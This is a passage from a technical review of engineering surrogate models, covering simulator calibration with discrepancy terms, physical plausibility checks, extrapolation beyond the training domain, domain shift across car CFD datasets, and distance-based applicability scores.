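The residual measures how far the predicted field is from satisfying the equation at a chosen point, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on it. *An interpretation of the Brownian bridge as a physics-informed prior* (2025) proves that, for the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat conduction among other things, minimising such a loss gives the same answer as a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. The penalty therefore favours fields that nearly satisfy the equation but does not force them to satisfy it exactly.

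Suppose 100 grams of air per second enter a duct, but an imperfectly converged training simulation has 102 leaving it. If the network's predicted outflow is u, the loss is (u − 102)² + λ(u − 100)², where λ is the weight given to conservation of mass. With λ = 1, the loss is smallest at u = 101, which matches neither the data nor the conservation law. With λ = 9, it is smallest at u = 100.2.

Training reduces the average residual only for the designs and points it covers. When the network makes a prediction for a new design, it applies its fixed weights, and nothing makes the result satisfy the equation. The engineer can calculate the residual of the new prediction and treat a large value as a warning.

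However, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. The steady temperature along a uniform rod with insulated sides follows a straight line. If the ends are at 20 °C and 100 °C, a predicted line from 30 °C to 100 °C has zero residual everywhere but is 10 degrees too hot at one end. The residual also does not measure errors in the equation itself, so a network that satisfies the RANS equations perfectly still has the error of their turbulence model.

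Some networks are built so that their predictions always satisfy a particular equation. In two-dimensional incompressible flow, a network can predict the stream function, whose derivatives give the velocity. The predicted flow then conserves mass for any design, although the velocities may still be wrong.

### Calibrating a simulator that is wrong

Engineers often calibrate a simulator before training a surrogate on it, which means adjusting uncertain parameters, such as a friction coefficient, to match measurements. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to do this that allows for faults in the simulator. Collins and colleagues write it as

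measurement(x) = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here θ is the true or best-fitting value of the parameter. The discrepancy δ(x) is now the difference between the simulator and the real system, not between two simulators. Engineers usually represent δ(x) as a Gaussian process and estimate it together with θ.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use an invented machine to show what can go wrong. The simulator assumes that the work done is βx, where x is the effort put in. Because of friction, the real machine does slightly less:

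work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true value of β is 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the estimates that result from ignoring the discrepancy when the measurements cover efforts from 0.1 to 4.

| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 standard deviations |
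| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 standard deviations |

With more data, the analysis gives a wrong value with less uncertainty. That value also depends on the range of efforts measured. With unlimited data, it would be 0.565 for this range but 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6.

O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up and then cools as its surroundings cool. A simple simulator calibrated on 91 measurements from early in the heating predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the true peak is 12.2.

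Adding a discrepancy term to the machine's simulator makes the range of plausible values for β much wider. The range no longer narrows around a wrong value, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the measurements become accurate and improve with more data, but more data do not improve predictions beyond that range.

The measurements cannot separate β from the discrepancy δ. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. A β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 fits this exactly, and so does a β of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17. The same is true at every other effort, so even unlimited data would leave β undetermined without prior knowledge about the discrepancy.

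Far beyond the data, a zero-mean Gaussian process brings δ back to zero, so the prediction falls back to βx. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, but a β of 0.57 predicts 11.4. The true β would predict 13, which is even further off, so the engineer would also need to know how friction losses grow.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. In O'Hagan's version, the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could justify these constraints from a basic understanding of friction. But reliable extrapolation also requires knowing about the discrepancy outside the measured range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

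### Can better calibration rescue extrapolation?

Li and Xiong (2026) are more optimistic in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. They argue that recovering the true physical parameters is the key to reliable extrapolation, and they propose a method that separates the discrepancy caused by wrong parameter values from the discrepancy that remains when the values are correct.

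Li and Xiong tested the method on mirrors used in chip manufacturing, which lose reflectance when heated. The simulator was a short formula that leaves out effects such as growing surface roughness. They calibrated it on measurements at temperatures up to 400 degrees, then predicted the measurements between 400 and 500 degrees.

| Method | RMSE in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% intervals |
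|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong's method | 0.011 | 100% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.023 | 60% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |

*Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) introduced the orthogonal method, which uses a prior that makes the discrepancy less likely to reproduce the effect of changing the parameters. Projected calibration selects the parameter values that bring the simulator closest to the measurements overall. Both methods gave narrow, stable parameter estimates but still predicted the hotter mirrors badly, so a narrow estimate is little evidence that a parameter is right.

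Li and Xiong's result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, which they altered for confidentiality. Their synthetic tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the true parameter is always exactly in the middle of the allowed range. A method that always returned the midpoint would have scored perfectly. Their method also relies on prior assumptions, including that the remaining discrepancy averages zero over chosen parts of the range. That assumption fails for the simple machine, because friction always reduces its work.

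Additional kinds of measurement may be a safer source of information. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends calibrating against several outputs or operating conditions at once. For the simple machine, measuring the heat produced by friction would help distinguish a low β from growing losses.

### Testing whether predictions are physically plausible

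Schneider (2026) argues in *Headlines and inside stories* that when engineers must act on a prediction before they can verify it, trust comes from a chain of steps they can test individually and whose limits of validity they know. Physical principles provide several such tests for a surrogate, and most need no new simulations.

Symmetry can put a lower limit on the error. A car with identical left and right sides has the same average drag in a crosswind from either side. If the surrogate predicts 0.290 for wind from the left and 0.296 for wind from the right, at least one prediction must be off by 30 counts or more.

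In limiting cases, the engineer knows the answer from theory. A simple machine must do no work at zero effort, and the predicted buckling load of a very slender elastic column should approach the value given by the textbook formula. These cases often lie at the edge of the training domain, so a surrogate that fails there may still be reliable in the middle.

Engineers can use conservation laws to check surrogates that predict whole fields. If a bracket carries 1,000 newtons and the predicted forces at its supports add up to 950, the prediction has lost 5% of the load. They should run the same check on the simulator's output, which may not balance perfectly either. A discrepancy term can also introduce such faults. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) warns that the corrected predictions may violate physical constraints unless the prior is carefully designed.

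Monotonic trends need more care because intuition can be wrong. Thickening part of a linear elastic bracket cannot increase its deflection at the point where a single fixed load acts, but it can increase the peak stress elsewhere. In Saves and colleagues' airliner study, fuel mass first fell and then rose with increasing wing sweep, so a test for a steady fall would have rejected a correct surrogate. When theory guarantees a trend, the engineer can build it into the surrogate. *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (2025) reports that such constraints improve accuracy and reduce uncertainty.

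All these tests can rule out a surrogate, but passing them does not show that it is accurate. For example, a surrogate that predicted the same drag for every car would pass the symmetry test.

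## What happens when a surrogate extrapolates

A surrogate extrapolates when it predicts outside its training domain, where it can be far less accurate than its test score suggests. Whether a prediction counts as extrapolation depends on how the engineer defines that domain. Physical plausibility tests cannot show whether the training data cover a design.

### Four definitions of the training domain

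Suppose a company trains a surrogate to predict the peak stress in steel brackets. Its data cover brackets 2 to 3 mm thick with loads of 1 to 2 kilonewtons (kN), and brackets 5 to 6 mm thick with loads of 4 to 5 kN. Whether the surrogate is extrapolating for three new brackets depends on which of four common definitions of extrapolation is used.

| New bracket | Within each variable's range | Inside the convex hull | Close to training data | Same physical regime |
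|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm, 1.5 kN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 mm, 3 kN | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 mm, 5 kN | Yes | No | No | No |

Checking each variable's range is easy, but it ignores combinations, so even a thin bracket with a heavy load passes. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the data. A design lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training designs, with no negative weights. The 4 mm bracket, for example, is halfway between a 2.5 mm bracket at 1.5 kN and a 5.5 mm bracket at 4.5 kN. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses linear programming to check whether such weights exist.

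The convex hull of the training data can include regions that contain no data. A definition based on density would exclude the 4 mm bracket because no training designs are near it, but the engineer would then have to choose a distance measure and a threshold.

The physical regime matters most for the third bracket. Bending stress is proportional to the load divided by the square of the thickness, so this bracket has 2.5 times the highest stress in the data. If the highest stress in the data is 150 megapascals, this bracket's is 375, which is enough to bend ordinary structural steel permanently. A regime can also change inside the other three boundaries, as it did when the thin panel in the buckling example switched from one bulge to two between training samples only 10 mm apart.

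### Why most new designs lie outside the convex hull

With many design variables, nearly every new design lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. One reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. If designs with two variables are spread evenly over a box, 81% of them have both variables in the middle nine tenths of their ranges. With 26 variables, only 6% have all of them there.

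Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about samples spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. If there are fewer than about

2^(d/2) / d

samples, the chance that a new one falls inside their hull approaches zero as d grows. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion samples.

Their further claim that the chance approaches one above the threshold is too optimistic, because the hull of N samples can never fill more than N/2^d of the ball. Suppose the line from the centre of the ball to each sample is the diameter of a smaller ball. Every point of the hull lies in at least one of these smaller balls, and each is at most half as wide as the large one, so its volume is at most 1/2^d as large. The hull of 500 cars with 16 shape variables, as in DrivAerML, would therefore fill less than 0.8% of the ball.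 The hull of the 8,000 cars in DrivAerNet++, with 26 variables, would fill at most about 0.01%.

Design variables usually fill a box, and the exact figures for a box are different. But *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also finds that the number of samples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions for several types of distribution.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used a trained neural network to summarise each image as 512 numbers, then kept a random selection of those numbers. With a million training images, 90% of new images fell inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

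Neural networks classify images that lie outside the convex hull of their training data well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform. The same reasoning applies to design surrogates. If a team holds out random designs for testing, nearly all of them will lie outside the hull of the training designs, so the test score already includes this mild extrapolation. The score does not show how well the surrogate would predict a car twice as long as any in the data, although that car is also outside the hull.

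Whether a design lies inside the hull also depends on how the engineer describes it. Suppose a flap 1,000 mm long turns about a hinge, and the training data include angles of 4 and 6 degrees. An angle of 5 degrees is between them, so it is inside the hull. But if the engineer describes the flap by the coordinates of its tip, all the positions lie on a circle, and no point on a circle is inside the hull of other points on it. The 5-degree position is 0.15 mm outside the straight line between the other two. The problem is much worse for neural surrogates that take a shape as thousands of surface points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* notes that the hull becomes useless as a test once there are more dimensions than samples, because the hull is then flat and new points almost never lie in it.

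### New geometry, new conditions and new physics

It often helps to identify whether a design's shape, operating conditions or physics are new. For a new shape under familiar conditions, the surrogate may need only a few more simulations of similar shapes. A new operating condition, such as a different speed or load, affects every shape. If the physics is new, a mechanism absent from the training data influences the result.

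*Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) provides 770 RANS simulations of a racing-car wing close to the ground, in which all three can occur. The simulations cover 27 airfoil profiles, including 15 for testing surrogates on unseen shapes. Of these 15, 11 are plain averages of the coordinates of two profiles from the main set. They are a mild test for a surrogate trained on the main set, because each new shape lies midway between two shapes in the training data.

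The operating condition is the ride height, set to 30, 45, 60 or 75 mm. A height of 20 mm would fall below this range and might also involve new physics, because the flow under a wing can choke at low clearances. Cenzato and colleagues also limited the wing's angle and twist so that none of the profiles would stall, so the data contain no examples of stall and a surrogate trained on them has no basis for predicting when it begins.

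Choosing better input variables can sometimes avoid extrapolation. Suppose the training data cover full-size cars at 20 to 40 m/s, and an engineer wants the drag coefficient of a half-size model at 60 m/s. The speed is outside the range, but at these speeds the drag coefficient depends on speed and size mainly through the Reynolds number, which is the same as for the full-size car at 30 m/s. A surrogate that takes the Reynolds number as its input therefore does not need to extrapolate.

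Changing variables does not help when the mechanism is missing. In the bracket example, the simulator may model steel as always springing back. It would then also predict 375 megapascals for the overloaded bracket, so the surrogate could match it perfectly and both would be wrong.

Sometimes the design is familiar but the input format is new. Many neural surrogates take the simulator's mesh as input, and a new design has no such mesh until someone generates it. In *SMART*, Hagnberger and Niepert (2026) tested surrogates on sport utility vehicles, giving them evenly spaced points instead of the simulation mesh. The error in air velocity rose from 6.8% to 25% for Transolver, a widely used neural surrogate, and from 6.6% to 141% for a mesh-dependent version of another network. The error of their own surrogate, which does not take the mesh as input, stayed at about 6%.

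### How each type of surrogate continues beyond its data

Outside the data, the type of surrogate largely determines the prediction. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the function x² between −3 and 3. The table compares their result for one common type of network, extended to x = 30, where the true value is 900, with what other surrogates would predict.

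| Surrogate | Behaviour beyond the data | Prediction at x = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic polynomial | Continues the same curve | 900 |
| ReLU network | Continues in a straight line, about 6x − 9 | 171 |
| Tree ensemble | Stays near the last training value | about 9 |
| Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and an assumed mean of 3 | Returns to the assumed mean | 3 |

**Polynomials** extrapolate perfectly only when the true response is a polynomial of the same degree or lower. Otherwise, the highest-power term dominates the prediction far from the data. In Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's example, a simple machine does 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x) units of work at an effort of x. A quadratic fitted at efforts of 0, 2 and 4 is accurate to within 1.5% over that range, and a cubic fitted at 0, 1, 2 and 4 is accurate to within 0.1%. At an effort of 30, the machine does 7.8 units of work, but the quadratic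 predicts −3.0 and the cubic predicts 22.7. The cubic has the larger error there, even though it is more accurate within the range of the data.

Tree ensembles divide the design space into regions and predict an average of the training values in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the prediction stays constant however far a design moves beyond the training data. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, trained 11 types of model on simple functions of a variable between 400 and 1,000, then tested them down to 20 and up to 1,400. The tree-based models and a nearest-neighbour model predicted flat lines outside the training range, even for y = x, and tuning their settings did not help.

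**ReLU networks** consist of units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero when it is negative. The network's output is therefore made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces continue indefinitely. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a simple ReLU network quickly become linear in every direction away from the data. A network like this can extrapolate a linear response well, such as the stress in an elastic part as the load increases.

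In Rocha and colleagues' experiment, the predictions of a network with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU used in many newer networks, the network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

The predictions of networks with many inputs may level off instead of continuing in a straight line. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that they tend towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. That constant is often close to the best single prediction for the whole training set, which for squared error is the average output. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to layers that keep the network's internal values within bounds. They also warn that people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than a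 wildly wrong number.

**Gaussian processes** return to their assumed mean far from the training data. With one training point, a prior variance of 1 and a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, the point has a weight of exp(−r²/2) in a prediction made at distance r from it, and the variance of that prediction is 1 minus the square of the weight.

| Distance from the training point | Weight on that point | Variance |
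|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The training point has almost no influence three length scales away, so the surrogate's prediction returns close to the assumed mean. This is safer than diverging as a polynomial does, but it can still mislead a search. If the training car has a drag coefficient of 0.320 and the assumed mean is 0.300, moving three length scales in any direction appears to reduce the coefficient by almost 0.020 (200 counts). The predicted variance is large there, but it only serves as a warning if the search takes it into account.

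A Gaussian process can extrapolate well if its length scale is long compared with the distance from the data. This is probably why Gaussian processes did well in Yu and colleagues' tests, where the functions were smooth and nearly straight. Linear regression and neural networks also did well there, so the results are weak evidence of how well a surrogate would predict a response with a peak or a jump outside the data.

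### Five surrogates on unfamiliar vehicles

The behaviour of a large neural surrogate on a new kind of vehicle is hard to derive from such rules, so it has to be measured. Nerrise and colleagues tested five neural surrogates trained on 436 DrivAerML cars on four other datasets. These were DrivAerNet++, SHIFT-SUV, which contains quarter-scale sport utility vehicles, and AhmedML and WindsorML, which contain simplified, block-like vehicle shapes. The datasets also differ from DrivAerML in their solvers, turbulence models, meshes or air speeds.

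The table shows the relative error in surface pressure for Transolver, one of the five. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1. The uniform-pressure column shows the error from predicting each vehicle's true average pressure at every point on its surface.

| Test data | Transolver without new data | Uniform pressure | Fine-tuned on 10 simulations | Trained from scratch on 10 simulations |
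|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML, held-out cars | 0.042 | | | |
| DrivAerNet++ | 1.020 | 0.771 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| SHIFT-SUV | 0.733 | 0.892 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| AhmedML | 1.041 | 0.881 | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| WindsorML | 0.794 | 0.694 | 0.255 | 0.427 |

Without new data, the surrogate was nearly useless on all four datasets. Across the five surrogates, only 4 of the 20 results beat a prediction of uniform pressure, all on SHIFT-SUV. Force predictions were no better, with the average drag error of GeoTransolver, a related network, rising from 0.8% on DrivAerML to 50% on DrivAerNet++ and 199% on SHIFT-SUV.

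Some of this error may come from mismatched conventions. WindsorML and DrivAerML use different axes, and Nerrise and colleagues did not convert them, so WindsorML's bodies lie on their sides in DrivAerML's coordinates. Pressure also depends on speed, as drag force does, so a surrogate that predicted the pressure pattern perfectly but scaled it for 38.9 m/s instead of 30 m/s would have a relative error of 0.68. An engineer should rule out such mismatches before attributing the error to the surrogate, though a user who overlooks them will still get the wrong answer.

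Ten simulations of the new vehicles helped Transolver far more than the 436 DrivAerML cars did. Even when the model was trained from scratch on those ten, its error was less than a quarter of the original on DrivAerNet++ and about a seventh on SHIFT-SUV and AhmedML.

Pretraining on DrivAerML helped little. Nerrise and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for five surrogates on four datasets, predicting both pressure and wall friction. Fine-tuning was more accurate in 17 of the 40 comparisons and less accurate in 23. The table makes fine-tuning look better than it was overall, since GeoTransolver's pressure error was higher with fine-tuning than with training from scratch on all four datasets. Most of the tests used only ten vehicles, so the small differences are uncertain.

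The advantage of pretraining may depend on how few new simulations there are. In a separate test on AhmedML with a sixth surrogate, fine-tuning reduced the error by 26% with one simulation and 8% with four. With 10, 20 or 40 simulations, fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch, and with 150 the two were about equal.

Fine-tuning Transolver on DrivAerNet++ also made it less accurate on the data it had learned from earlier, raising its error on DrivAerML from 0.042 to 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues' remedy, Georeplay, keeps some DrivAerML simulations in the training. It favours cars that resemble the new ones and uses their updates only when these agree with the updates from the new data. This reduced the DrivAerML error to 0.096 without raising the error on DrivAerNet++. Replaying random DrivAerML cars worked almost as well in this case, with errors of 0.072 on DrivAerML and 0.200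 on DrivAerNet++.

### Similar shapes are not enough

Nerrise and colleagues derive a bound that separates differences in shape from other differences between datasets:

|target error − source error| ≤ L × D + δ

D is the average distance between the shapes in the two datasets when they are matched as closely as possible. L is the most the surrogate's expected error on the target data can change per unit of distance. δ is the largest difference in expected error between the two datasets for the same shape. Nerrise and colleagues call δ the physics shift, but it also includes differences in the solver, mesh and operating conditions.

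Suppose the source error is 0.04, L is 5, D is 0.02 and δ is 0.9. The target error can then be as high as 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.04. Adding source cars with exactly the same shapes as the target cars would lower this limit only to 0.94, which explains how a surrogate can fail on a familiar shape. Engineers cannot use the bound to predict the error in advance, because estimating δ requires simulations of the target designs.

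The measured distances fit this explanation. The typical DrivAerNet++ car was 0.020 body lengths from its nearest DrivAerML training car, hardly more than the 0.018 for held-out DrivAerML cars, yet Transolver's error was 24 times as high on the DrivAerNet++ cars. However, each distance compares only 1,024 random points from each surface. By a rough calculation, two such samples from the same car would be about 0.02 apart, so the measure may be too coarse to show how similar the shapes are.

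The distance measure does separate the road vehicles from the block-like bodies, whose typical distances were 0.034 and 0.036. With drag included, fine-tuning won 9 of 15 comparisons on DrivAerNet++ but only 5 on SHIFT-SUV, the other road-vehicle dataset. It won 5 on AhmedML and 4 on WindsorML, the two datasets of block-like bodies. If closeness in shape determined whether pretraining helped, fine-tuning should have won more often on both road-vehicle datasets than on the block-like ones.

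### Broader training data

DrivAerML is a narrow dataset for pretraining, since it contains only variants of one car at one speed. Nerrise and colleagues cite a study that used broader pretraining, *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues, 2026), in which fine-tuning did produce more accurate models than training from scratch.

Nerrise and colleagues also trained two surrogates on all five vehicle datasets together. This reduced the pressure error on DrivAerML by 12% for one surrogate and 13% for the other, compared with training on DrivAerML alone. The error on DrivAerNet++ fell by 1% to 2%, and on the other three datasets it changed by at most 6% in either direction. But when they left one dataset out of the training mixture, the error on that dataset was 6 to 20 times that of a surrogate trained on it.

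### Testing on held-out regions

An engineer can estimate how well a surrogate extrapolates by holding out a whole region of the design space instead of random designs. In Yu and colleagues' method, the engineer sorts the training designs by one variable, trains the surrogate on the first 80% and tests it on the last 20%, then repeats this from the other end and for every other variable. With 16 variables, this takes 32 refits but no new simulations. Comparing each error with the error from a random 80/20 split separates the effect of extrapolation from that of having fewer training designs.

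Some public datasets include tests of extrapolation. Cenzato and colleagues list WindsorML, which has separate tests for unfamiliar shapes and drag values, and AirfRANS, a set of 1,000 airfoil simulations with tests for unfamiliar Reynolds numbers and angles of attack.

Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSHIFT*, did the same for hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. They split each dataset along its most influential variable and defined an easy, a medium and a hard shift. A change in the inputs can misrepresent how hard a shift is, so they also measured how easily a classifier can distinguish the simulated results on either side of the split. The score is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors.

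| Task | Easy shift | Medium shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Electric motor | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Heatsink | 0.77 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

By this measure, the hard shift for electric motors is milder than the easy shift for any other task. A surrogate that passes a "hard" extrapolation test may therefore have been tested on only a small change in the physics, so the engineer should check how much the simulated results changed as well as how far the inputs moved.

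Tests on held-out regions also cannot assess a surrogate beyond the existing data. If none of the simulated wings stalls, no split into training and test sets can show how the surrogate would behave on one that does.

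## Measuring how far a design lies from the training data

Holding out whole regions shows how well a surrogate extrapolates in general, but an engineer with one new design also needs to know how unusual that design is. A distance score estimates this without a simulation. The engineer represents each design by, for example, its design variables or points on its surface, and chooses a formula for the distance between a new design and the training designs. The engineer then uses the training designs to set a threshold and flags any new design whose score exceeds it.

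### Distance formulas and thresholds

The simplest warning comes from a range check. A design passes if each of its variables xⱼ satisfies

minimum of variable j in the training data ≤ xⱼ ≤ maximum of variable j in the training data

The Mahalanobis distance D also takes account of correlations between variables:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training designs and S is their covariance matrix. With a single variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

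Suppose an archive contains cars 3.6 to 5.2 metres long with wheelbases of 2.3 to 3.1 metres. Length has a mean of 4.4 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4, wheelbase has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are a car's distances from the two means in standard deviations, then

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

| New car | z₁ | z₂ | Range checks | D² |
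|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m long, 3.0 m wheelbase | 1.5 | 1.5 | Passes both | 2.4 |
| 5.0 m long, 2.4 m wheelbase | 1.5 | −1.5 | Passes both | 45 |

If the two variables are normally distributed, 99% of cars from the same source have a D² below 9.2. The second car is far above that limit because long cars in the archive have long wheelbases.

Leverage is a closely related score:

h = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ

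Each row of X is a training design, and x is the new design written as a row. Yu and colleagues note that chemists use leverage to judge whether a model applies to a new compound. If each row includes a 1 for the constant term, the leverage h equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1) for n training designs. With 200 cars in the archive, the second car's leverage is 0.23, about 15 times the average for the training cars.

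Both scores treat the training data as a single elliptical cloud. In the earlier example of two separate groups of brackets, the 4 mm bracket in the empty gap would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero if the groups were equally large. The mean distance to the k nearest training designs avoids this problem:

dₖ(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest training designs)

The engineer has to scale the variables first, or the result will depend on their units.

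To set the threshold, the engineer calculates dₖ for each training design, excluding the design from its own neighbours, and takes a high percentile of the results, such as the 99th. If the data contain several cases of the same shape, like the airliner at ten angles of attack, the engineer should exclude every case of that shape. Otherwise most shape distances will be zero, and almost every new shape will trigger a warning.

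A threshold set this way becomes looser as the data become sparser. Suppose one company has simulated spoiler angles of 0, 2, 4, ..., 20 degrees, and another has simulated only 0, 10 and 20. With k = 1, the thresholds are 2 and 10 degrees. The first company gets a warning for angles above 22 degrees, but the second gets one only above 30, even though it has much less data. Passing the check therefore means only that a design is no farther from the training data than the training designs are from one another.

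Some shapes have no common set of design variables. The Chamfer distance compares them as two sets of surface points, P and Q:

d(P, Q) = ½ × (average distance from points in P to their nearest points in Q + average distance from points in Q to their nearest points in P)

Nerrise and colleagues first align the axes, centre each vehicle and divide its coordinates by its length. The formula averages over the whole surface, so changes to small parts barely affect the distance. If a spoiler covering 1% of a car's surface moves by 5% of the car's length, the distance is at most 0.0005 car lengths, far less than the sampling error of about 0.02 in their measurements.

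### Where optimizers go

Randomly chosen test designs usually pass such checks, but designs from an optimizer often do not. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, measured this for airfoils with the score

d₅* = d₅ / (99th percentile of d₅ among the training airfoils)

The distance between two airfoils is the root-mean-square difference between their surface coordinates after scaling both to the same length. A d₅* above 1 means an airfoil is more isolated than 99% of the training airfoils.

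The reference set held 27,117 records of supercritical airfoils, which are shaped for flight near the speed of sound. Of 3,405 airfoils from optimization runs, 99.6% exceeded the threshold. The median d₅* was 0.24 in the training set and 6.90 among the airfoils from optimization runs.

The optimizers also changed the shapes in ways that were uncommon in the training data. The three main directions of variation among the training airfoils accounted for 92.7% of the variance in that set, but only 27.2% of the variance among the optimizers' airfoils. Widening the original sampling range along those three directions would have missed most of the shapes the optimizers tried.

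A surrogate's errors can draw a search away from the training data, but a search can also leave the data without them. In one run, the optimizer used the simulator instead of a surrogate, and its best designs still exceeded the distance threshold. Some candidates it tried along the way were much farther from the data than those designs. A surrogate guiding the same search would have to make predictions for those candidates too, so adding training data only around the expected optimum would not be enough.

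Checking the operating conditions would not have revealed the shift. The optimization cases had Mach numbers from 0.71 to 0.76, well within the training range of about 0.10 to 0.85, and their angles of attack and Reynolds numbers were also within range.

The size of the shift depends on the reference set. A dense set of similar airfoils gives a small threshold, so a d₅* of 6.90 does not mean errors are seven times as large. For three-dimensional wings, the median was 1.57 when the optimizer changed the cross-sections and 3.82 when it changed the outline. These figures use different distance measures, so they cannot be compared directly with the airfoil result.

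In *ShapeBench* (2026), the search for low-drag cars probably exploited the surrogate's errors. All the optimizers found cars with very low predicted drag but visibly unrealistic, drooping rears. The errors were smaller on the benchmark's airfoil tasks. Compared with an airfoil simulator, the surrogate was off by at most 2.67% for the best designs on one task and by about 9% on another.

An optimizer can also reach designs unlike those in the training data without taking any variable outside its training range. Martinsson Bonde, Kokkolaras and colleagues (2023), in *A similarity-assisted multi-fidelity approach to conceptual design space exploration*, optimized a structure at the rear of a jet engine for low volume and high stiffness. They scaled each of eight variables to run from 0 to 1 and measured each design's root-mean-square difference from the nearest simulated design. The designs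 with the least material combined thin walls, few vanes and a large vane angle, a corner of the design space that the 99 training designs hardly covered. They scored 0.25 to 0.35, while two designs picked at random would typically be about 0.41 apart. The team states that the search stayed within the training ranges, but lists a maximum vane angle of 20 degrees for the training data and 25 for the search, so some designs may have been outside those ranges.

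### Distance is not error

Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, prove a bound that shows how distance relates to error:

error at x ≤ error at x₀ + (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to x₀

Here x₀ is a design with a known error, and L₁ and L₂ are the fastest rates at which the simulator's output and the surrogate's prediction can change with the design. Suppose the surrogate is off by 2 drag counts at one flap angle. If both rates are 2 counts per degree, the error half a degree away is at most 4 counts. If they are 40 counts per degree, as they might be near stall, the error could be as high as 42 counts. The distance score is the same in both cases. Engineers rarely know these rates.

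Distance can still be a useful guide to average error. Martinsson Bonde and colleagues tested three surrogates of the engine structure's deformation on 731 further simulations, and the average error of all three generally increased with distance from the nearest training design. A different similarity formula gave almost the same trend. But *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) points out that an individual design with a low score can have a larger error than one with a high score. Martinsson Bonde and colleagues therefore advise against rejecting designs on distance alone, and suggest using it to decide where to run more simulations.

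A model's errors can also set the threshold, if enough of them are known. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) estimates the density of the training data around each new point and learns a cutoff from the model's errors. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) adds a warning based on this kind of cutoff to models of 33 materials properties. One version warns when the density is so low that the model would probably do worse than a naive baseline. This cutoff has a practical meaning that a percentile of distances lacks, but a surrogate can beat a naive baseline and still be too inaccurate to compare two similar designs.

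Irrelevant variables make distance a poorer guide to error. With 26 independent, normally distributed variables, 99% of designs have a D² below 45.6. A design that is 4 standard deviations from the mean in one variable and ordinary in the other 25 has a D² of about 16 + 25 = 41, which is within that limit. If that were the only variable, the design's D² would be 16, well above the limit of 6.6. Irrelevant variables can also cause false alarms, because a design may be unusual only in variables that do not affect its performance.

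The engineer can reduce this problem by giving more weight to variables with high sensitivity indices. However, those indices are calculated over the training domain, and a variable with little effect there may matter a great deal outside it.

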